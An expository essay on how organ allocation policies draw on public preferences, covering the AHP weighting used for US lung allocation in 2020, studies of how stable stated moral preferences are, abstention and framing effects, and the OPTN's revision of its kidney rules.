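If the participant had instead said that placement efficiency was moderately more important than waiting list survival, the preferences would be circular. The weights would come out at exactly one third each, just as they would for someone who thought all three criteria equally important. Only the consistency ratio, now 1.15, would reveal the problem. This check can detect careless or contradictory answers, but not a consistent misunderstanding of what a criterion means.

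The numbers assigned to the words also affect the weights. If "moderate" stood for 2 and "strong" for 3, the participant's original answers would produce weights of 54%, 30% and 16%. Kennedy reports that defenders of the 1-to-9 scale cite experiments in which it worked best for judging the relative distances of cities. That is only modest support, because the importance of a value, unlike a distance, has no right answer to test the scale against. Kennedy also describes a later criticism that someone can prefer criterion A to B more strongly than C to D and still get weights that imply the opposite. This can happen only when the answers are inconsistent, but a consistency ratio below 0.1 doesn't rule it out.

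The most disputed objection to the AHP is rank reversal, where adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose three criteria have equal weight. Option A scores 1, 9 and 8 on them, B scores 9, 1 and 9, and C scores 1 on each. The standard AHP divides each score by the total for that criterion, which puts B ahead of A by 0.47 to 0.45. Adding D, an exact copy of B, raises those totals most where B is strong. A now leads with 0.37, while B and D have 0.29 each. Some defenders reply that users should list every option before they start and add criteria if two options look the same. Critics have shown that a near copy can also reverse the ranking.

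The OPTN used the AHP only to compare criteria. It rates each candidate on fixed scales, so a new candidate can't make two others swap places. If it used the AHP to compare candidates with one another, such swaps could happen, which would be a serious flaw because the waiting list changes daily.

### Who took part in 2020

The OPTN opened its exercise to the public during a consultation from 4 August to 1 October 2020. It advertised the exercise on its website and through emails and presentations to its patient committee, regional meetings, professional societies and patient organisations. It also asked the people it contacted to pass the invitation on, for instance to their transplant patients. Miller and Alcorn count 196 respondents.

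They compared six attributes, which makes 15 pairs: medical urgency (expected survival on the waiting list), post-transplant survival, candidate biology, being under 18, being a prior living donor, and placement efficiency. Candidate biology covers blood type, height and sensitisation, all of which can make a suitable donor hard to find. OPTN (2020) gave the lung committee this breakdown of participants on 15 October:

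| Role | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% |
| Patients, living donors and families | 31% |
| Organ procurement professionals | 9% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 7% |
| General public and others | 5% |
| Tissue-typing laboratory professionals | 4% |

The patient group had 57 members. Two thirds were transplant recipients or their relatives, and 17% (about ten people) were candidates or their relatives. Many members lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff told the committee that informed participants mattered more than a large sample and that the exercise was not an opinion poll.

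Across all participants, being under 18 received 22% of the weight, being a prior living donor about 12%, and placement efficiency 10%. Urgency, post-transplant survival and biology shared the remaining 56%. Most groups ranked being under 18 and post-transplant survival near the top, urgency and biology in the middle, and prior living donation and placement efficiency at the bottom.

The widest split was between organ procurement staff and everyone else, not between patients and professionals. Procurement staff ranked prior living donors first and biology last, and they gave placement efficiency more weight than other groups did. The OPTN suggested that the staff were thinking of kidney allocation, where prior donors already have priority, and of the difficulty of sending blood samples across the country for testing. Some living donors on the patient committee were uncomfortable about going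 ahead of sicker patients.

Every group gave post-transplant survival more weight relative to urgency than the LAS did. The LAS gave it 33% of the two measures' combined weight, while the lowest share from any group was 44% and several groups were close to 50%. The committee's members had done the exercise themselves and gave post-transplant survival only 25%.

Some of this gap arose because people interpreted the question differently. The exercise defined post-transplant survival as one-year survival. Committee members answered on that basis and saw little reason to give it much weight, since nearly all recipients survive a year. Many public participants wrote comments about longer survival. Committee members said they too would have answered differently if the question had been about the long term.

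### What the answers meant in miles

The most revealing part of the process came on 21 October, when staff showed the committee what each set of weights would mean for real candidates. These are the main comparisons that OPTN (2020) recorded:

| Equivalent to being this many nautical miles closer | Old rules | Committee's answers | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more LAS point | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |
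| One day less expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| Being incompatible with 99.99% of donors instead of none | 0 | 3,960 | 3,275 |

A child or a prior living donor anywhere in the country would also go ahead of an otherwise identical adult at the deceased donor's hospital.

One member found the distances unsettling and said their answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers. This is direct evidence for an old objection to the AHP. The question of how much more important urgency is than placement efficiency has no clear meaning unless people know how much urgency and how many miles are at stake. If a weight of 10 points is spread evenly over 1,000 miles, each mile is worth 0.01 points, but over 5,000 miles each is worth only 0.002. Two participants might have given the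 same answer and meant different things if one was thinking of a two-hour flight and the other of crossing the continent.

Kennedy summarises the classic reply that the method is meant to capture a person's subjective sense of importance and doesn't need an outside frame of reference. This reply is weak for organ allocation, where policymakers multiply the weights by rating scales that participants have not seen. It may be good enough for someone choosing a car, who can look at the result and think again.

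Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed scenarios like the patient profiles in the kidney study. They rejected it because they thought it worked less well with patients. The AHP was also hard for some patients, who told a committee member that it felt like playing God. The OPTN defended the exercise by saying that it was only one phase and the committee could still adjust the weights. The exchange rates and an online tool for re-ranking sample candidates gave members a chance to reconsider. A member suggested showing the exchange rates to the wider transplant community as well, but there was no time to repeat the exercise before the committee had to request its first simulations.

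### From the answers to the adopted weights

Over two meetings in October, the committee discussed each pair of attributes and took informal polls. Members ranked priority for children above medical urgency by 13 votes to 1, with one calling them equal. Several relied on the "fair innings" argument, that a child has had less life than an adult and so has a stronger claim to more. One member was unsure how to justify putting a 17-year-old ahead of a 19-year-old who was close to death. They ranked both urgency (9 to 3) and biology (18 to 0) above post-transplant survival.

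The weight on proximity changed the most, which worried members from smaller hospitals and from the Midwest, where some programmes flew out for 80 to 90% of their organs. One member proposed keeping the old weight at first and changing it in later revisions (OPTN 2020, summary of the second meeting). Staff replied that the committee could choose 80% instead of the 10% from the exercise, and advised modelling several options.

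The committee simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds. The first round tried placement efficiency at 6%, 11% and 40%, and the second at 10%, 15% and 20%. The weights it finally proposed were one of the six sets in the second round:

| Attribute | Weight | How candidates earn the points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25% | Rises as expected survival without a transplant falls, most steeply in the last days |
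| Post-transplant survival | 25% | Rises evenly with expected survival over five years |
| Blood type | 5% | Rises steeply for types that fewer donors suit |
| Sensitisation | 5% | Rises steeply as the share of incompatible donors grows |
| Height | 5% | Rises steeply for very short or very tall candidates |
| Under 18 when listed | 20% | All or nothing |
| Prior living donor | 5% | All or nothing |
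| Travel efficiency | 5% | Falls fastest between 45 and 90 nautical miles, as teams switch from driving to flying |
| Proximity efficiency | 5% | Full points within 45 nautical miles, with a sharp fall up to 90 |

The three biology attributes account for 15% of the score. Patient access accounts for 25%, divided between being under 18 and being a prior living donor. The committee chose the curve for waiting list survival for reasons of fairness. A candidate who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances by waiting one day, while a candidate who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth.

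The committee kept placement efficiency at 10%, the weight participants had given it. In the simulations, this weight reduced deaths on the waiting list without increasing the number of flights. Children received a weight of 20%, slightly less than in the exercise, because a higher weight hardly improved their simulated chances of a transplant. For blood type, the simulations suggested that about 5% would even out transplant rates and that more than 10% would overcorrect (the OPTN later revised how blood type counts). The committee also gave sensitisation and height 5% each, although it had little data on sensitisation because lung programmes often didn't report it.

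The committee departed most clearly from the exercise in the weight it gave to prior living donors. Participants wanted about 12%, while ten committee members had voted to remove the priority altogether, mainly because living donors hardly ever need a lung. The committee settled on 5% for anyone who had donated any organ, in line with the advice of the OPTN's ethics committee, and reasoned that a higher weight would have to be taken from another attribute. It also needed a legal argument for the priority, since federal law requires medical criteria. Miller and Alcorn argued that living donors had undergone surgery as patients, unlike people who give money to transplant research.

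While the first simulations were running, the committee also extended the post-transplant survival prediction from one year to five. Participants' comments had asked for a longer view, and an analysis had found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year predictions. The change helps explain why post-transplant survival ended up with 25% and biology with 15%, even though no member had preferred post-transplant survival in the October poll, when it still meant one-year survival.

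Participants had given urgency and post-transplant survival about equal weight, and the final score also weights them equally, but the longer prediction of post-transplant survival changed what equal weight means. When both were measured over one year, participants' answers implied that one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted about as much as 0.9 extra days after a transplant. If the new post-transplant scale runs from zero to five full years, its 25 points are spread over five times as many days. One day less on the waiting list then counts as much as five extra days after a transplant on average, and more than that for candidates close to death. Nobody had asked participants whether they would accept this five-to-one trade. Post-transplant survival can still have a large effect on the ranking, because the longer prediction separates candidates by more days than the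 old one did.

The exercise's influence is hard to judge because the simulation results and the participants' preferences agreed on most weights. It probably had the most effect on distance. The results showed that both committee members and the wider group wanted distance to count for far less, which made a large cut in its weight easier to defend. The committee overruled the participants where it had strong views, as on living donors.

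The board's briefing also describes the exercise inconsistently. Miller and Alcorn write that participants wanted about a quarter of the score for each survival measure, and elsewhere that they gave biology about 40%. These figures and the weights for the other three attributes add up to well over 100%. The 40% is probably a mistake, since most groups had ranked biology in the middle.

The proposal drew 237 comments during public consultation in August and September 2021, and fewer than 1% of respondents opposed it. This time the OPTN asked people directly whether 10% was the right weight for efficiency and whether the two survival measures should count equally. Some respondents argued for less weight on post-transplant survival because it is harder to predict than survival on the waiting list, but the committee kept the weights as they were.

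### A British survey about lungs

Kennedy used the AHP to choose between complete policies, not to set the weights of a score. UK rules offer most lungs to transplant centres in sequence, and he wanted to know which kind of national, score-based system patients and clinicians would prefer. He simulated ten such systems. Five varied the balance between survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant. The other five also varied that balance but gave single lungs to some patients with interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs, so that one donor could help two people.

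Kennedy's survey reached 62 clinicians and 100 people contacted through a patient group. Of those 100, 74 were transplant recipients and only 7 were on the active waiting list. Respondents compared four goals in pairs: fewer waiting list deaths, more extra life from a transplant, longer survival after it, and shorter waits. They did not see the simulated policies or their results. Kennedy calculated each person's weights, left out waiting time, and counted a vote for whichever policy best fitted the other three weights.

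He counted votes because averaging can hide disagreement. If one person rates goal A 9 times as important as goal B, and another rates it one ninth as important, the usual AHP average is 1, the same as if both people had rated the goals equally important.

| Simulated policy | Waiting list deaths a year | Average extra life (days) | One-year survival | Patients and families | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
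| Post-transplant survival only | 77 | 2,522 | 83.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Post-transplant survival counts double | 51 | 2,459 | 81.8% | 15% | 21% |
| The same, with single lungs | 31 | 2,165 | 79.3% | 29% | 24% |
| Equal balance, with single lungs | 33 | 2,197 | 79.6% | 4% | 6% |

Patients and clinicians were divided in much the same way, and Kennedy found more disagreement within each group than between them. The preference for post-transplant survival resembles the American result, and might arise because both samples included many more transplant recipients than candidates still waiting. However, the clinicians also tended to favor post-transplant survival. The seven candidates in Kennedy's sample were spread across the options, but they are too few to show whether the mix of patients explains the preference.

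When Kennedy asked people to rank the four goals directly, reducing waiting list deaths came first on average in both groups. Yet the most popular policy had more than twice as many of those deaths as the runner-up. Part of the explanation is that the winning policy was the best of the ten both for extra life and for survival after a transplant, so it drew votes from people who cared most about either goal. Those who put waiting list deaths first (38% of each group) mostly had to choose another policy.

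We can't tell from the votes whether people would accept the policy's consequences. Compared with the runner-up, it added almost a year more to recipients' lives on average, but 46 more people died on the waiting list every year. Kennedy thought that avoiding those deaths might more than make up for the smaller gain, and recommended that any further survey explain such trade-offs before asking participants what they prefer.

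## How stable and how representative stated priorities are

Participants in the kidney exchange survey and the US lung exercise each answered once. If their answers would have changed a week later or with different wording, the resulting weights partly reflect when and how they were asked. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but only in surveys and simulations, and mostly with hypothetical choices between patients.

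### The same question twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) repeatedly gave the same people the same choices over two weeks. For the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people through Prolific, an online panel, and asked each to complete ten sessions of 60 choices between two kidney patients. The profiles listed the years of life each patient would gain, elderly dependents, years of waiting, expected working hours and obesity. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them hard to recognise, so anyone who finished all ten sessions saw each pair 20 times. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

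Three of the six pairs had an obvious winner, and on those people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three were real trade-offs, where people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years, had waited five and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had none. People chose A 53% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the departure rate was 10% for the one pair that really divided them. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10–18%.)

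These percentages make a single survey look more reliable than it is, because identifying a person's usual answer takes many repetitions. Given how much participants varied, two answers picked at random from the same person on one of the divisive pairs would differ about one time in five.

The closeness of the choice best predicted whether people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each attribute, added up a total for each patient, and found that answers were less stable when the two totals were close (the rank correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54 on the divisive pairs). This is slightly circular, because answers to the repeated pairs helped to determine the estimated weights. But a later study of 404 people estimated the weights from the other pairs only, and close choices still predicted changed answers. Haste doesn't seem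 to be the cause. For the pair described above, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. A confirmation screen also let them go back, and they did so less than 2% of the time, which rules out most accidental choices.

People change their answers on close calls, which complicates deriving weights, because only close calls show how many years of waiting someone would trade for a year of life. If one patient would win under any plausible weights, people's answers give no information about which weights to use.

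The wavering distorts the scores more than the ranking. Suppose 80% of people usually prefer A to B, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A single survey would then show 72% for A. A would still rank first, but the ratio between the two Bradley-Terry scores would fall from 4 to about 2.5. That would hardly matter if the scores were only used to break ties, but it would matter in a points system that added them together, because the gaps between scores would have shrunk just because people were unsure.

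The obvious way to deal with unstable answers is to ask again. If a person's answers vary independently, and 14% of them differ from the usual one, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to about 5%. Researchers would only need to repeat the close comparisons, since answers to the easy ones hardly change. Boerstler and colleagues argue that no policy on a matter this serious should rest on a study that didn't test for changes over time. Their data support repeating questions to detect unstable answers, but they didn't test whether this leads to rules that people would find more acceptable.

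### Noise or a change of mind

Taking a person's majority answer makes sense if the variation is noise, but not if the person has changed their mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish the two. They described patients by eight attributes, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney, and ran up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These 404 departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

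The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how closely the models agreed. They split participants at the median on both measures, so "unstable" only means less stable than the median participant.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer attributes, starting from simple rules |
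| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer attributes, starting from more complex rules |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many attributes but changed their importance |

The first two rows are the hardest to interpret. People who come to rely on fewer attributes might be tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they value, or they might have worked out what matters to them, in which case their late answers are. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which explanation is right, although the two require opposite treatment of the same data. Methods exist for giving recent answers more weight and for discounting noisy ones, but choosing between them requires knowing why the answers changed.

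One result suggests more than noise. When the researchers trained a model on one session and used it to predict the same person's later choices, its errors for the 153 people in the last row increased as more questions went by, in three of four tests. Random noise would have made the model equally inaccurate throughout, so these people's answers seem to have drifted, though possibly out of boredom. The main finding about prediction is that errors were 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first under one standard method. This is less informative, because no model can correctly predict two opposite answers to the same question.

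In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because each session model was based on 60 answers, while each model in the comparison between people was based on all of a person's sessions. Session models fitted to the answers of an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed on only 89% of pairs, so real people fell about nine points short of a perfectly consistent participant.

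### Rules that a weighted sum can't follow

If people's choices don't show why they change their answers, researchers can ask them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public, held between January and July 2024. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing allocation rules. They discussed which attributes should count, then decided three cases while explaining their reasoning. Two of the cases came from the pairs on which Boerstler's participants had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

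Half the participants used a threshold or some other non-linear rule. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, which may be where this threshold came from. Others ignored an attribute when the two patients differed only slightly on it, or let one attribute change the importance of another, for example by counting dependents only if the patient was young enough to have small children.

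A weighted sum can handle some of this. An all-or-nothing rating scale, like the US lung score's for age, would capture a yes-or-no view of dependents. If dependents should matter more for young patients, the designers can add an attribute for the combination, although the list soon gets long. Ignoring small differences is a deeper problem. One participant looked first at the years of life to be gained, and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and take three invented patients:

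| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 10 | 2 |
| Ivo | 14 | 1 |
| Jun | 18 | 0 |

Hana beats Ivo because their years are close and she has more dependents. Ivo beats Jun for the same reason. But Jun beats Hana because their years differ by eight, which is not close. No score can reproduce these three choices, whatever rating scales it uses, because a score always puts patients in a single order.

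A score may still be the right tool. A match run has to put candidates in a single order, so an allocation system could not adopt this participant's rule as it stands. But designers could use the rule's underlying judgement that very small differences shouldn't decide who gets an organ, which they could do under the old lung rules.

Participants were also less certain than a survey would have shown. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some wanted more information before deciding. One picked a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." While giving their reasons, four changed their minds about whether an attribute should count. One of them first dismissed working hours after the transplant as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

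The interviews thus support the proposal to collect reasons along with choices, but they also show that asking for reasons can change the choice. That may be an improvement if policy should reflect people's considered views. The evidence is limited, because interviews with twenty people can show that such rules exist but not how common they are, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. When the researchers described several decision strategies, many participants said that weighing attributes was closest to what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not exact numbers.

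### Choosing the next question

Long surveys tire people. Active learning can shorten them by having software use a respondent's earlier answers to pick the next question that should be most informative, often a choice between options the respondent seems to value almost equally. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, using 50 simulated respondents for each setting, who answered up to 50 questions.

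When the simulated preferences were stable and had the form the software assumed, active learning beat randomly chosen questions. When a respondent suddenly switched to new weights, the better of two active methods recovered within about 20 questions if patients had five attributes. With ten attributes, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their earlier questions suited preferences that no longer existed. The advantage also shrank or vanished when respondents used if-then rules or information the software didn't have.

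The better method kept its advantage when respondents had fixed weights but answered unpredictably whenever two patients were nearly equal. It lost nearly all of that advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. The case for active learning therefore depends on which kind of instability real people have, which is hard to tell from their choices alone. Active learning seems a reasonable way to save time in a survey with few attributes. Random questions are safer for a long list of attributes, and other researchers can also reuse the answers with a different model.

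### When people would rather not choose

Both the repeated surveys and the original kidney exchange survey forced participants to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 kidney allocation choices to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also decide to flip a coin.

| | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
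|---|---|---|
| Votes for the more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| Votes for the less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| Coin flips | – | 275 |
| Popular patient's share, ignoring coin flips | 83% | 89% |
| Popular patient's share, splitting coin flips equally | 83% | 77% |

People who were allowed to choose a coin flip did so in 30% of their answers. If they did so only when they were indifferent, splitting those answers equally between the two patients should have reproduced the 83% support for the more popular patient in the group that had to choose. It gave 77% instead, and ignoring the coin flips gave 89%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many of these people evidently preferred one patient but did not think their preference should decide who got the kidney.

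McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin did so. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give the two patients very different scores.

A second experiment, with 132 people in each group, compared explanations for the coin flips. Some participants were best described as flipping when the patients were nearly equal, others as flipping when both seemed highly deserving, and no single explanation fitted everyone. Each person's model rested on only 20 answers, so the sorting of individuals is rough. (*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later offered language models a similar coin-flip option.)

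A survey in Israel suggests that abstention matters for real policy too. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* (Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut, 2020) compared public answers with the national points system. When asked to choose between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old, 71.5% of respondents had no preference, 20% chose the younger patient and 5% the older. The official system gives the younger patient 2.9 points and the older one 1.4. Respondents weren't simply avoiding hard questions, since only 12% had no preference between a patient with a 70% chance of success who had waited four years and one with a 90% chance who had waited one. On that question, 45% chose the better prognosis and 39% the longer wait, and the points system also narrowly favours the better prognosis.

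Letting people abstain has the most direct experimental support of the proposed repairs, because McElfresh and colleagues varied only that option and the votes changed. An exchange would then have to decide how to handle abstentions. It could treat two profiles as tied when most people decline to choose, and fall back on waiting time or a lottery. McElfresh and colleagues left open what the best outcome would be for a group of undecided people.

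### Sharing organs between groups

Many people appear to want each patient to have a chance at an organ, even when one patient would clearly benefit more. In the 1990s the physician Peter Ubel and the economist George Loewenstein began asking people to divide organs between groups. For *The Efficacy and Equity of Retransplantation* (1995), they asked 138 people to distribute livers among candidates who had either a 70% or a 30% chance of surviving a transplant. Giving 100 livers to the group with the 70% chance would save 70 people, while splitting them equally between the groups would save 50.

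Some participants read that a blood marker explained the difference in prognosis, while others read that the candidates with the worse prognosis had already had one transplant. *One and done?*, a later article on repeat transplants, reports that participants favoured candidates with the better prognosis, and did so slightly more when the other candidates had already had a transplant. Yet fewer than one in five participants gave the repeat candidates no organs.

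Prospective jurors in another experiment, *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers*, did much the same when the patients were children. Fewer of them split the livers equally as the gap in prognosis widened, but even when the prognoses differed by 60%, fewer than a quarter gave every liver to the group with the better prognosis. In *Distributing scarce livers* (1996), Ubel and Loewenstein also asked people to explain their decisions, and concluded that the public places a very high value on everyone having a chance, even if considerably more patients die as a result.

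Part of the preference for sharing in these results may come from presenting candidates in groups, which would weaken the results as evidence against allocating organs purely by expected benefit. *Grouping Promotes Equality* (Colby, DeWitt and Chapman, 2015) described the same candidates either as one group or as two groups divided by hospital name. People who saw one group mostly gave organs to the candidates who would benefit most. Those who saw two groups divided the organs more equally between the groups and accepted a smaller total benefit, although the hospital made no moral difference. A match run ranks individuals, so the grouped format, which produces the strongest preference for sharing, is the least like real allocation.

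Research on other kinds of health care shows that a small change in the options can shift people's stated priorities. Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, built on their earlier finding that most people would rather offer a weaker screening test to everyone in a public insurance programme than a better test to half of them. The preference for wider coverage was weaker when the wider option covered only half of the population. If people had simply valued reaching more patients, this change shouldn't have mattered so much. Leaving nobody out seems to have a special appeal, which disappears when some people will be left out anyway.

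In *How stable are people's preferences for giving priority to severely ill patients?* (1999), Ubel gave each of 479 prospective jurors in Philadelphia one of six versions of a question about allocating resources between severely ill patients who would improve a little and moderately ill patients who would improve a lot. Minor changes of wording significantly reduced the priority they gave to the severely ill. When the questionnaire explicitly offered an equal split, most people chose it.

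Most of the kidney studies asked people to choose one patient from a pair, which has the opposite bias because it leaves no room for sharing. Someone who thinks heavy drinkers should get a third of the kidneys has to choose the light drinker every time, just like someone who thinks they should get none. A tie-break built on those answers would give every contested kidney to the light drinker. Freedman's random draws of weights come closer to sharing, although she introduced them to represent disagreement between people, not one person's wish to divide the kidneys.

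Researchers can deal with framing effects by asking the same question in several formats and relying only on findings that hold across them. Ubel's results from jurors give some support to this approach. How strongly the jurors prioritized severely ill patients depended on the wording, but he still concluded that many people give such patients priority even when others would benefit more. A policymaker could use that finding as a reason to include urgency in a score, but couldn't use it to set the weight.

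### Drinking, smoking and blame

The kidney exchange survey did not establish why people gave heavy drinkers lower priority. *Allocation of transplantable organs* (Ubel, Jepson and colleagues, 2001) had examined that question in an experiment that asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. One group had a history of drinking or smoking and a worse prognosis. In some scenarios the habit had caused the organ failure, and in others it affected only the prognosis.

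On average, the jurors gave the drinkers or smokers 33 of the 100 organs. They gave significantly fewer when the habit had caused the disease, so responsibility counted in addition to prognosis. The results did not differ significantly between alcohol and tobacco. It is unclear how much of the gap between 33 and an equal split of 50 came from blame, because the group with the habit had the worse prognosis in every scenario.

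Interview participants followed the same two lines of thought. Some looked forward and asked whether a patient who used to drink would take care of a new kidney, while others looked back and held the patient responsible, especially if the patient had been warned. A third group thought past behaviour shouldn't count, or wanted to know whether the patient had been treated for addiction. *One and done?* cites a British survey of university employees in which 72% agreed that it should matter whether alcoholism had caused the liver disease, compared with 91% who agreed that the ability to survive and benefit should matter.

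A survey can separate these motives by stating that both patients have the same prognosis, or by varying prognosis and responsibility independently.

Ubel and colleagues also found that people who had never smoked discriminated most against patients with unhealthy habits, and current smokers least. A survey with too few smokers would therefore exaggerate how much the public wants to penalise such patients. Researchers can correct for this by recruiting or reweighting participants to match the population, provided they asked about smoking.

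### Whose answers

Patients, professionals and the general public often disagree about allocation, though not in a consistent direction. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which a large representative sample of the public and a group of health professionals ranked principles for allocating kidneys. The public mostly put equity first, including need, waiting time and help for patients who are hard to match. The professionals favoured utility, such as giving the best kidneys to those expected to live longest. But in a German interview study also cited there, patients and their representatives prioritised people with a higher life expectancy.

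*Benefit in liver transplantation* surveyed 502 people. Patients who were waiting for a liver or had received one favoured treating the sickest first, while medical staff, medical students, and other university staff and students tended to favour benefit. Unlike in the Australian study, people who were neither patients nor in medicine tended to agree with the medical staff. In Kennedy's British lung survey, patients and clinicians divided much as they did in this liver survey. In the United States, *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation* (2019) found little public support for allocating livers by waiting-list risk alone.

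Some of these contradictions probably come from differences in the organs and in the questions asked. Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, but nothing comparable exists for most people with liver failure, so "sickest first" means something different for each organ. Ranking abstract principles is also a different task from choosing between patients. *One and done?* cites a review of 15 studies of community preferences that found conflicting results and no broad consensus on how to balance maximum benefit, moral deservingness, "fair innings" and other criteria.

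Participants in the kidney studies were mostly online volunteers, a weakness that a representative sample would fix. The US lung exercise never aimed for a representative sample. But sampling can't settle how much say each group should have. Suppose 70% of patients and 40% of everyone else want to treat the sickest first, while the rest want to prioritise benefit. The pooled majority favours the sickest if patients make up more than a third of the sample, and favours prioritising benefit if they make up less. In a sample that matched the general population, transplant patients would be a tiny fraction, so their view would have almost no effect on the result.

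## Public deliberation over age and benefit in kidney allocation

Survey participants choose between the options that researchers give them and can't object that the options are wrong. People had more chance to object when the OPTN rewrote its rules for allocating deceased donors' kidneys. Between 2003 and 2014, it held hearings and public forums, invited written comments, and discarded two major proposals before settling on a third. David G. Robinson recounts the process in *Voices in the Code* (2022) and considers it a flawed but encouraging example of patients and other non-experts shaping a life-and-death algorithm.

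### Why the old rules needed changing

The kidney rules originally favoured candidates whose tissue type closely matched the donor's, because less closely matched transplants often failed. As anti-rejection drugs improved, the OPTN reduced that priority, and waiting time gradually became the main factor. The kidney committee argued in OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) that ranking by waiting time may seem fair but doesn't account for candidates who can't survive the wait. Ranking this way also sent long-lasting kidneys to people with few years to live, while younger recipients outlived poorer kidneys and returned for another transplant.

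Recipients had also grown older. American Medical News (2011) reported that people aged 18 to 34 received 30% of kidneys in 1990 but only 13% in 2009, while the share for those aged 50 to 64 rose from 23% to 39%. Using simulations, Alan Leichtman of the University of Michigan and his colleagues estimated that the rules wasted more than 35,000 years of post-transplant life every year, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The estimated annual loss was more than 10,000 years when counting only those that patients would not have lived without a transplant.

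### Ranking candidates by years of life gained

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a study of ranking candidates by net survival benefit. The resulting measure, life years from transplant (LYFT), is a candidate's expected survival with a particular kidney minus their expected survival on dialysis. A candidate who would live 25 years with the kidney and 10 on dialysis gains 15 years, while one who would live 12 years with it and 6 on dialysis gains 6. OPTN (2008) sought comment on a single score that combined LYFT with donor quality and time on dialysis.

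Hundreds of surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors discussed the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas in February 2007. Robinson described the meeting in a panel discussion published as Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023). Analysts showed the audience a simulation in which the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties rose from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties fell by about half.

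The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. By looking after himself, he had kept his kidneys working for decades. Under LYFT he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if they had failed sooner, so he argued that the rule would punish him for staying healthy. His daughters, who have the same disease, might face the same penalty. Robinson adds that LYFT would have favored people who were healthier to begin with, and that these people tended to be wealthier and whiter.

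Robinson said in a talk for Data & Society that the planners abandoned LYFT after the Dallas meeting, but they took another two years to do so. The OPTN asked for comments on it in September 2008 and held a second forum in St Louis in January 2009, where participants wanted something simpler. The committee's stated reasons for dropping it were more practical than Grawe's. A candidate's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals with long lists feared they couldn't keep every candidate's medical tests up to date. Robinson puts more weight on fairness. Fairness and practicality probably both mattered, so it is hard to credit the change to patients alone.

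### Matching donors and recipients by age

The next proposal, released in February 2011, tried to change who got which kidney while keeping everyone's chance of getting one roughly the same. The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the candidates with the longest expected survival, and the other 80% would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update* records general agreement with the first part and concern about the second. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist and physician at the University of Chicago, told Newsday that many people in their fifties and sixties could live another 20 years or more with a good kidney, and called the plan age discrimination.

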